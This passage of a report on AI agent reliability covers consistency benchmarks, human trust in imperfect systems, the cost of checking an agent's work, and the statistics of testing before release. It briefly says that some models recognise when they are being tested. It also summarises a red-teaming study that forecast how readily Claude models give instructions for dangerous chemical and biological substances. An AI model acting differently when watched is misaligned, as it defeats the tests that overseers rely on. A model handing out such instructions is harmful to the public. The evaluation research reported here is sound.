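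### Findings by dimension

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show which measures changed on the corrected airline tasks.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
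|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration and rule-keeping improved greatly, while outcome consistency barely changed. However, the consistency score does not show a large improvement that an airline would notice. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent largely because it failed most tasks every time, whereas GPT-5.5 succeeded at most of them. Small differences in the score also mean little with only 26 tasks. If a single task went from three successes in five runs to five, the score would rise by about 0.04, more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

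Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, but overall consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.76. Outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The overall score rose less because the newer model varied more in how it reached its answers, particularly in the order of its actions. Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

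Consistency on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict consistency on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's overall consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

Most models scored close to 1 for coping with tool faults and changed data formats. The result for faults is less impressive than it looks because, in the researchers' pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. On those figures, only about 2% of calls, rather than 20%, would reach the agent as failures.

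Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69 for prompt robustness and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misreading often does no damage. On the open web, a slight misreading can start a completely different search. The refund agent is probably more like the airline agent, although its customers will reword their requests in more ways than GPT-4o did.

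Calibration can improve while discrimination worsens. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matched its overall success rate more closely, but was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A deployer that sent the model's least confident answers to employees for review would catch few of the errors.

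Newer models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and serious breaches were rare. The most common breach in every model was an incorrect charge or refund, the kind of error the retailer has most reason to worry about.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks represent a narrow range of work. They also used only one program per benchmark to connect the models to their tools, and a different program could change the scores. In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still listed the same 15 models and included a note that the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. Its results therefore cover no models released after May 2026.

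### Identical text in financial tasks

Banks often want a stricter kind of consistency, because an auditor may ask them to reproduce an output months later. In *LLM Output Drift*, IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested how often five models produced exactly the same text on repeated runs. The three tasks were answering questions about American banks' annual reports, writing short client messages in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. Each model ran each task 16 times at a temperature of 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

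At temperature 0, the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B (about 7 and 8 billion parameters), gave identical text in 100% of runs on all three tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion parameters, did so in 12.5% of runs, or two in 16. Two models in between, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Medium-2505, were fully consistent on database queries but only 75% and 56% consistent on questions about the annual reports.

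Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, and that variation in very large models comes from their architecture. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it included only one model of 120 billion parameters. The gap between 16 matches and two is far too large to be chance, but it could come from that model's size, its design or the software that ran it. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment provides a direct counterexample. After the company changed the kernels, Qwen3-235B, a model almost twice as large, gave 1,000 identical replies.

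Sixteen runs also leave each score quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a perfect result runs from 80.6% to 100%, so a model that departs from its usual text almost one time in five could still have scored 100%. For the 12.5% result, the interval runs from 3.5% to 36%. The researchers say that GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.5% "regardless of configuration", but their results include 31.3% for database queries at temperature 0.2. That difference may well be chance, since more randomness should not make outputs more alike.

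Exact matching can also exaggerate differences that don't matter. "We have approved your refund" and "Your refund has been approved" would count as a mismatch, even though the customer gets the same money. Khatchadourian and Franco defend this strict standard for banks, arguing that auditors may reject a system over even small edits. They also measure factual drift, which counts changes in cited sources and changes in numbers beyond a 5% tolerance. A better test for a refund agent would record the decision and the exact amount in each run and ignore the wording.

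Identical text can also be wrong. A program that refused every refund request in the same words would score 100% for consistency. Khatchadourian and Franco write that "Determinism controls randomness, not truthfulness". They did not compare how often the five models were right, so their results cannot show that a bank would make better credit decisions with a small model. A bank that followed their advice might get the same mistake every time, but it could at least reproduce the mistake and look for the cause.

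### Whether better models make the measures unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that these measures are redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. If the objection holds, developers could focus on accuracy, and reliability would follow.

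They accept that this is true at perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the patchy and erratic agents do. They expect models to remain short of perfect accuracy, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

The available scores support the first part of this reply, since even the best results on the corrected airline tasks were only a little above 80%. The top score on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers a related set of airline tasks, was 80.0% on November 20, 2026. GPT-5.1 achieved that score, but it is older than several models in the Princeton study, so the ranking may not show what the strongest models can do.

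The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker for a deployer. A retailer's refund requests do not become harder each year just because researchers write harder tests. An agent might reach 99.9% accuracy on them. Its outcome consistency would then have to be at least 0.996, so measuring it would add almost no information.

The other dimensions would still matter. An agent could be right 99.9% of the time on the test wording and much less often on customers' own messages, which only a test of prompt robustness would reveal. At 10,000 requests a month, 99.9% accuracy also leaves about ten errors. The accuracy figure would be the same whether those errors were minor, such as small underpayments, or serious, such as refunds sent to the wrong people's accounts.

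## How errors and unpredictability affect trust

Suppose the refund agent recommends a decision on each claim it passes to an employee, who can accept or override the recommendation. The agent's accuracy then matters less than whether the employee accepts the right recommendations and overrides the wrong ones. Experiments support some, but not all, of the common argument that unpredictable errors make this nearly impossible.

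### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system whose output one cannot fully check. Reliance is the observable act of using or accepting that output. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) point out in *Plan-Then-Execute* that the two are closely related, but neither directly reflects the other. An employee with 200 claims to clear by five o'clock may approve a system's recommendations without trusting them, while a colleague who trusts the system may still redo its work because he will have to explain any mistake.

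A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. People may place a lot of trust in an agent that writes polite, fluent refusals, even if it lacks those properties.

An organisation that deploys an AI system needs trust that matches the system's performance. Too little trust leads to under-reliance, in which people reject output that was better than their own, while too much leads to over-reliance, in which they accept output that is wrong. The company selling the system may simply want customers to trust it more, but raising everyone's trust reduces under-reliance and worsens over-reliance.

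In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) found that higher trust can bring little improvement in results. They asked 1,511 people to predict whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Participants gave a first estimate, saw an AI system's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved their estimates towards the AI's. Someone who went from 40% to 50% after the AI estimated 60% moved half the distance and scored 0.5.

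Some participants saw explanations of the AI's estimates, and some learned the actual outcome after each couple. The explanations did not reliably raise trust. Seeing outcomes did, but the final predictions improved only modestly. Some people who saw outcomes overshot the AI's number, and others moved away from it, often after following advice that had turned out worse than their own first estimate.

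### The argument from unpredictable errors

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use an imperfect system well only if they can tell where it is likely to fail.
2. They cannot learn this if its failures follow no visible pattern.
3. People who cannot tell where a system fails will either abandon it or check everything it does.
4. An organisation therefore loses most of the benefit of an unpredictable system, even one that is usually right.

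The patchy and erratic agents show why the argument is appealing. An employee can limit checks to gift-card orders with the patchy agent, but has no such shortcut with the erratic one.

The third premise looks weakest, because people can instead keep accepting the output without checking it. The best-known experiments on these premises are fairly old and used simpler systems than today's agents. One used a statistical formula, one a game with an invented AI, and one a simulated program that answered questions.

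### Learning a pattern of errors

The game comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Online workers watched objects pass along an imaginary assembly line while an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead press a button that produced the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object, since at 80% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

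In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Workers gradually learned rules like this. One worker started overriding Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before about round 45. Worker-AI teams scored lower when the rule had more parts or the objects had more features.

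The researchers then made the rule less reliable. In two versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but never wrong about the others. The share of workers making the best choice rose over time in both. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%.

This supports the second premise, though the experiment was small. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the results of the worst-performing quarter, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. The last version also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the rule earned 4 cents when Marvin was always right about such objects. In the last version Marvin was wrong about 15% of them, so accepting earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85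 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and workers who always pressed the button instead lost very little.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that a deployer choosing between two equally accurate systems should take the one whose errors follow a simpler pattern. Even a slightly less accurate system may give better joint results if its users can tell when to override it. They also warn about updates, citing earlier experiments in which a more accurate version worsened joint results because it failed where users had learned to trust the old one. If the vendor replaces the refund agent's model, the errors might move from gift-card orders to split deliveries, and an employee who doesn't know this will keep checking the gift-card orders.

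### Abandoning a system after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people give up on imperfect systems. It reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to predict how successful business students had been. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some had seen the model's forecasts and the true results.

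The model was more accurate in every experiment. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. But in all four experiments that varied what people had seen, participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for participants' own forecasts.

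People judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

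These experiments show that visible errors can lead people to reject a better system. They don't show that unpredictability was the reason, because the researchers never compared a model whose errors had a clear pattern with one whose errors had none. Participants also had to rely entirely on either the model or the person, whereas the retailer's employee can accept some recommendations and override others. That freedom seems to matter, because *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported from three further experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

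### Confident errors and slow recovery

Some systems state how confident they are, which may help users identify wrong outputs even when they know of no pattern in the errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the stated confidence is misleading. Participants judged 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each answer, participants saw a confidence percentage, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct.

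Normally the system was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was correct. One group saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with 70–100% confidence. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. Five correct answers given with low confidence had a smaller negative effect on people's bets.

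The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
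| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five such errors, people were still betting over a cent less than the first group at the end of the game, long after the system's confidence had become reliable again. Their judgement recovered better than their willingness to bet. After nine errors, for example, the share of correct judgements rose from 72% to 84%, while the average bet barely changed. People seem able to relearn when a system is right but still hesitant to act on that knowledge.

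The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it is weak evidence about recovery over weeks of work. Five confident errors in a row is also a harsh test. But the rest of the time, the simulated system's confidence was an unusually good guide to whether its answers were right. Based on the ranges the researchers used, a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one about 96% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5 on the simulated airline tasks, so the retailer's employee would start with a much less reliable guide.

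### Strange errors and unclear errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether a language model's failures on easy tasks put users off more than its failures on hard ones. The study involved 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

Each participant first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some people and the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The software picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, not their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

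More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, but participants were far from abandoning the tool. If they had expected it to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively. This is a drop of 20 cents, whereas bids fell by only six. The participants who had seen the fewest errors bid furthest below these values. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so.

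The type of error mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a gap of about five cents reliably, so it could have missed a smaller effect, and there were hints of one. In a questionnaire, errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard tasks did. Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks.

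Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing alignment from clarity. A system's pattern of errors is aligned if it matches what users already expect, and clear if users feel certain where the system will succeed and fail. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly but cannot read a sentence. Its abilities are nothing like a person's, but people know what it can do. In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams were surprising but about as easy to notice as errors on hard ones, so the two patterns differed in alignment but probably not much in clarity.

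If this account is right, the retailer's staff could work comfortably with the patchy agent, even if its errors seem odd, but not with the erratic one. The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is evidence against the popular idea that strange errors drive users away. They expect unclear errors to reduce reliance more than strange ones, but they did not test errors scattered at random, so we don't yet know from their experiment whether unpredictability drives users away.

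### When the person makes the error

In many workplaces, customers or patients see a human expert working with an AI system. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) examined whom people rate lower when the expert makes mistakes. They showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none. Depending on the version, he checked his work in a reference book, asked an AI system, or had an AI system monitoring him throughout. He corrected every error, so the scan always ended well. The researchers combined the results with those of 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising.

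The expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including perceived expertise and willingness to use the expert again. Among the 219 people who saw an AI system involved, the errors had no measurable effect on trust in the AI.

The study suggests that people hold an error against whoever visibly made it, even when someone or something else corrects it. It does not show that people forgive AI more readily than humans, which would be the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found, because the AI system was designed never to make an error. It also leaves open how patients would have reacted if the AI had misled the technician. The researchers did not directly test whether the effect on trust in the human was larger than the effect on trust in the AI, and their participants watched simulations with nothing at stake.

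### Accepting wrong output

Over-reliance may be the greater danger with language-model agents, because their mistakes often look like good work. In a study by He and colleagues, 248 people used such agents for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, supervise the steps, or both.

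This involvement helped people repair poor plans and failed steps, but it did not make their trust match the agent's actual results. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also demanded a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse. The retailer might therefore gain less than it hopes from showing an employee the agent's reasoning.

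*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practitioner's text, summarises research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. An employee who has to open three screens to verify a delivery date will probably do so less often than one who sees the date beside the recommendation.

Rare errors make careful checking harder to sustain. If an agent gives one wrong recommendation in 200 and an employee reviews 100 a day, she will find, on average, at most one error every two days. On most days, approving every recommendation unread would have the same result as reading them carefully. People can therefore stop checking an agent's recommendations while it still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

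### Unreliability in surveys

Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interview study of 80,508 users of its Claude models in 159 countries. Of these users, 26.7% mentioned it, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy and 21.9% for loss of human autonomy. An AI interviewer questioned them in December 2025, and Claude sorted their answers into categories.

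In a separate count of how people described AI's effect on decisions across the whole interview, 37% described unreliability as a harm and 22% described better decisions as a benefit. This was the only one of five pairs of harms and benefits in which the harm came up more often. Of the people who mentioned unreliability, 79% had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of all lawyers had experienced it, but lawyers also had the highest rate of decisions that AI had actually improved. Many people evidently kept using AI despite bad experiences.

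The participants were active users who found AI useful enough to keep using it, so the study missed anyone who had quit because of errors. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made the answers more positive.

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. The most common fears were job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). The published results do not list unreliability as a separate fear, so they do not show how it would have ranked. Respondents also compared AI with humans at 14 kinds of work. The share who said AI was at least as good was lowest for service and support (44%), which is close to the retailer's case.

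Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts to do so. These figures measure trust in institutions, and someone who distrusts AI companies may still rely on a chatbot every day. Both surveys come from a company that sells AI.

### When checking cancels the time saved

One participant in Anthropic's interviews complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" on output that sounds certain and is often wrong. The size of this tax depends on how long checking takes. Suppose an employee needs *h* minutes to handle a claim by hand and *c* minutes to check the agent's recommendation, and that she redoes the share *e* that turn out to be wrong. If she checks everything, each claim takes *c* + *eh* minutes on average. She saves time only if

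*c* < (1 − *e*)*h*

If a claim takes six minutes by hand and the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking must take less than 5.4 minutes for the agent to save time, assuming wrong claims are redone by hand. With a two-minute check, the average claim takes 2.6 minutes instead of six. But if the person checking has to find the order and reread the policy, the check may take nearly as long as the original task, which would eliminate the saving.

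A more accurate agent saves her little time while she still checks everything. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the average time only from 2.6 minutes to 2.06. Lijo (2026) calculates a similar limit in *Counting the Bandages* for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professional jobs. When a person reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times. A newer model would face the same limit unless people could check its work faster.

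The alternative is to check less and let some errors through. Lijo argues that measuring only time is then misleading, because the time saved has to be weighed against the extra errors. He proposes a break-even figure, the cost per missed error at which the losses equal the value of the time saved.

Suppose the retailer considers spending two minutes checking each of the agent's 10,000 monthly decisions. That would take about 333 hours and cost £5,000 at £15 an hour. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 customers a month and the checks would catch every case, the retailer would pay £100 per error caught. Checking everything makes sense only if a wrongful refusal costs more than that, counting both the harm to the customer and the lost business. If it costs less, the retailer could reasonably check nothing, even though it does not know which customers the agent will wrongly refuse. The third premise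 is therefore too strong as a claim about what sensible organisations must do.

The retailer can also narrow the search even if it cannot predict individual errors, because wrongful refusals occur only among refusals. If the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, checking just those would cost £1,000, or £20 for each error caught. This would not find any wrongful payments, but even a rough idea of where errors lie can make checking much cheaper.

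Lijo also offers a theoretical model of a worker whose trust matches the system's performance. This worker spends less time checking as the system improves, but the share of errors that slip through stays the same until the system is good enough to need no checking. Checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so halving the rate from 10% to 5% saves as much time as halving it from 2% to 1%. If the model is right, a retailer that buys a better agent should expect faster reviews rather than fewer mistakes. Workers who trust the system too much finish even sooner, but overall they lose more time to their errors than they saved.

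A useful warning signal can directly reduce the amount of checking. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, found that people had to review 100% of a tool's output when it did not indicate its confidence, because they had no basis for skipping anything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut this to 49%, and errors stayed within the allowed limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well cut the share only to 44%, made the tool take 2.3 times as long, and was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit.

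## How much a test before release can prove

The retailer would have less to check each month if it knew before release that its agent seldom makes mistakes. Suppose testers send the agent 300 sample refund requests and it decides every one correctly. To get from that result to a decision to release, the managers have to reason roughly like this:

1. The system passed these tests.
2. The tests resemble real use.
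3. The system will stay the same.
4. It will therefore perform well in use.

Any of the three premises can be false while the others are true. Even if all three are true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because an agent that makes a fair number of mistakes can still pass 300 tests.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the agent decides a share *p* of all requests wrongly, and the testers draw *n* requests at random and independently. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before a clean result had less than a 5% chance of happening. The boundary is where

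(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations.

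After 300 tests without an error, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions among the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 tests without an error, equal to three months' worth of requests. If a person took two minutes to check each decision, at £15 an hour, checking them all would cost £15,000.

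The true error rate may be far below the limit, but a bad agent can also pass by luck. An agent that gets one request in 200 wrong has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests. With larger tests, even good agents may fail. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 tests, while one with a tenth of that error rate has a 74% chance. In practice, an agent is likely to pass a test that demonstrates a given error rate only if its true rate is much lower.

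The 95% in such claims describes the testing method, which gives a clean result no more than 5% of the time when an agent's error rate is above the limit. It is not the probability that this particular agent's error rate is below the limit. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which uses the test results to update what the assessor believed beforehand.

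*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such earlier evidence, on the grounds that "It is better to be candid than conservative". If the vendor's record at similar shops counted as 700 clean tests, the retailer would have the equivalent of 1,000, and the limit would fall to 0.3%. But somebody has to judge how much another shop's record should count, and it could count for very little if that shop has a different returns policy.

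The first premise also depends on how the testers reached the clean result. If the vendor kept rewriting the instructions until the agent handled all 300 requests correctly, the agent may have been fitted to those requests, and the retailer needs to test it on new ones. The testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Testers who didn't count gibberish as a failure would miss a substantial problem with GPT-OSS, though they would miss almost nothing with Gemma.

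### Repeated runs and new cases

Testers could make 300 test runs by running 30 requests ten times each, which takes less work than testing 300 different requests because they have to work out only 30 correct decisions. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses every gift-card order, and gift-card orders make up 2% of requests. A random sample of 300 different requests has only a 0.2% chance of containing no gift-card orders. For a random sample of 30, the chance is 55%, however many times the testers run each request.

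Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If testers choose *n* questions at random and run each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

[Var(*x*) + E(σ²)/*K*] ÷ *n*

Here *x* is the model's long-run average score on a question, so Var(*x*) measures how much this average differs between questions. E(σ²) measures how much the score varies between runs of the same question. Running each question more times shrinks only the E(σ²) term, while adding questions shrinks both terms. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

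Testers still need repeated runs to tell a patchy agent from an erratic one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, reports that a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models were more consistent from run to run, but their accuracy varied more between questions. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. The retailer wants to know the accuracy on the wider population, which is more uncertain because the estimate also depends on which questions the testers happened to pick.

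A vendor that advertises 9,000 tests may have written 300 requests and had a language model reword each one 30 times. Rewording a request adds more information than repeating it, but less than writing a new one. Miller measured the effect of related questions in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. When he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty in the average score, was about three times as large, so the questions were about as informative as one-ninth as many independent ones.

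Even unrelated requests can fail together if they share conditions. Salako and Zhao add to the usual calculation the probability that one failure will be followed by another. If tests are independent, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 300 in a row about 5% of the time. By their formula, if each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another and the overall rate stays at 1%, the agent passes 300 in a row about 73% of the time. Its failures come in long runs, so the stretches without failures are long too. Testers who send all 300 requests on one October afternoon could easily hit such a stretch, when the policy search is working normally and no holiday returns are due.

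### Tests that resemble real use

The rule of three sets a limit on the error rate only for the kind of request the testers sampled. If employees made up the requests, the limit may not hold for requests from customers. A random sample of past customer messages would be better, but customers may write differently once they know that a machine is reading. Some recent models also show signs of recognising tests, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave with customers.

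Another difficulty arises in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on data like the training data. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many equally valid solutions. Which model a developer gets may depend on chance.

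Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a program that recognises objects in photographs, using the same data and code each time and changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation reduced every copy's accuracy, and the wider spread shows that the size of the reduction depended partly on chance in training. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict scores on pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped.

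They found a similar problem in software that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on this camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally well calibrated probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could have bought either copy based on similar test results.

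These models were much smaller and more specialised than today's language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The logic still applies, because a test cannot distinguish between two models that differ only on cases it leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests of the behaviour that the application requires. Testers can compare results across groups of cases, which also helps to uncover bias. They can also change the conditions, for example by using a new camera, or make matched pairs of cases. The retailer could send its agent the same coat request twice, changing only the purchase date from before the holiday extension began to after it began. The agent's decision should change with the date, but stay the same if only the wording changes.

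### A system that stays the same

Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests returns to zero whenever the vendor changes the model or the instructions. Few retailers could run 30,000 new tests for every update. Most small changes probably leave most of the old evidence valid, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, as Cooper and colleagues' tests with the automatically inserted date showed. Because of underspecification, a new model that matches the old one's score on the retailer's tests may still handle gift cards differently if the tests contain none.

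A fix needs its own evidence because it also changes the system. In November 2026, American regulators began examining whether a software update had failed to stop Waymo's driverless cars from passing stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

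### Forecasting rare behaviours

Testers can learn more from a clean result if they measure how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that a particular message will produce a particular unwanted output, which they call the elicitation probability. A message with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing that output may look safe in a single run. Testers can estimate the chance by running the message many times, or sometimes from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

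The next step is to rank the test messages by this probability and see how quickly the worst cases get worse as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues write *Q*(*n*) for the level that only one message in *n* exceeds. They found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest messages in the test, then use the formula for a much larger *n*.

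Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 messages to estimate how often its agent might promise a refund on an order that doesn't exist. The riskiest 1 in 100 messages each have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing such a promise, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log *Q* falls from 4 to 3, a drop of a quarter for a tenfold increase in the number of messages. If this pattern continues, the next values are 2.25 and about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 messages should therefore have about a 0.6% chance of producing the promise, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. If the testers had run each of their 1,000 messages once, they would probably have seen no false promises.

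The researchers tested the method on several Claude models by trying to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all set-ups, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

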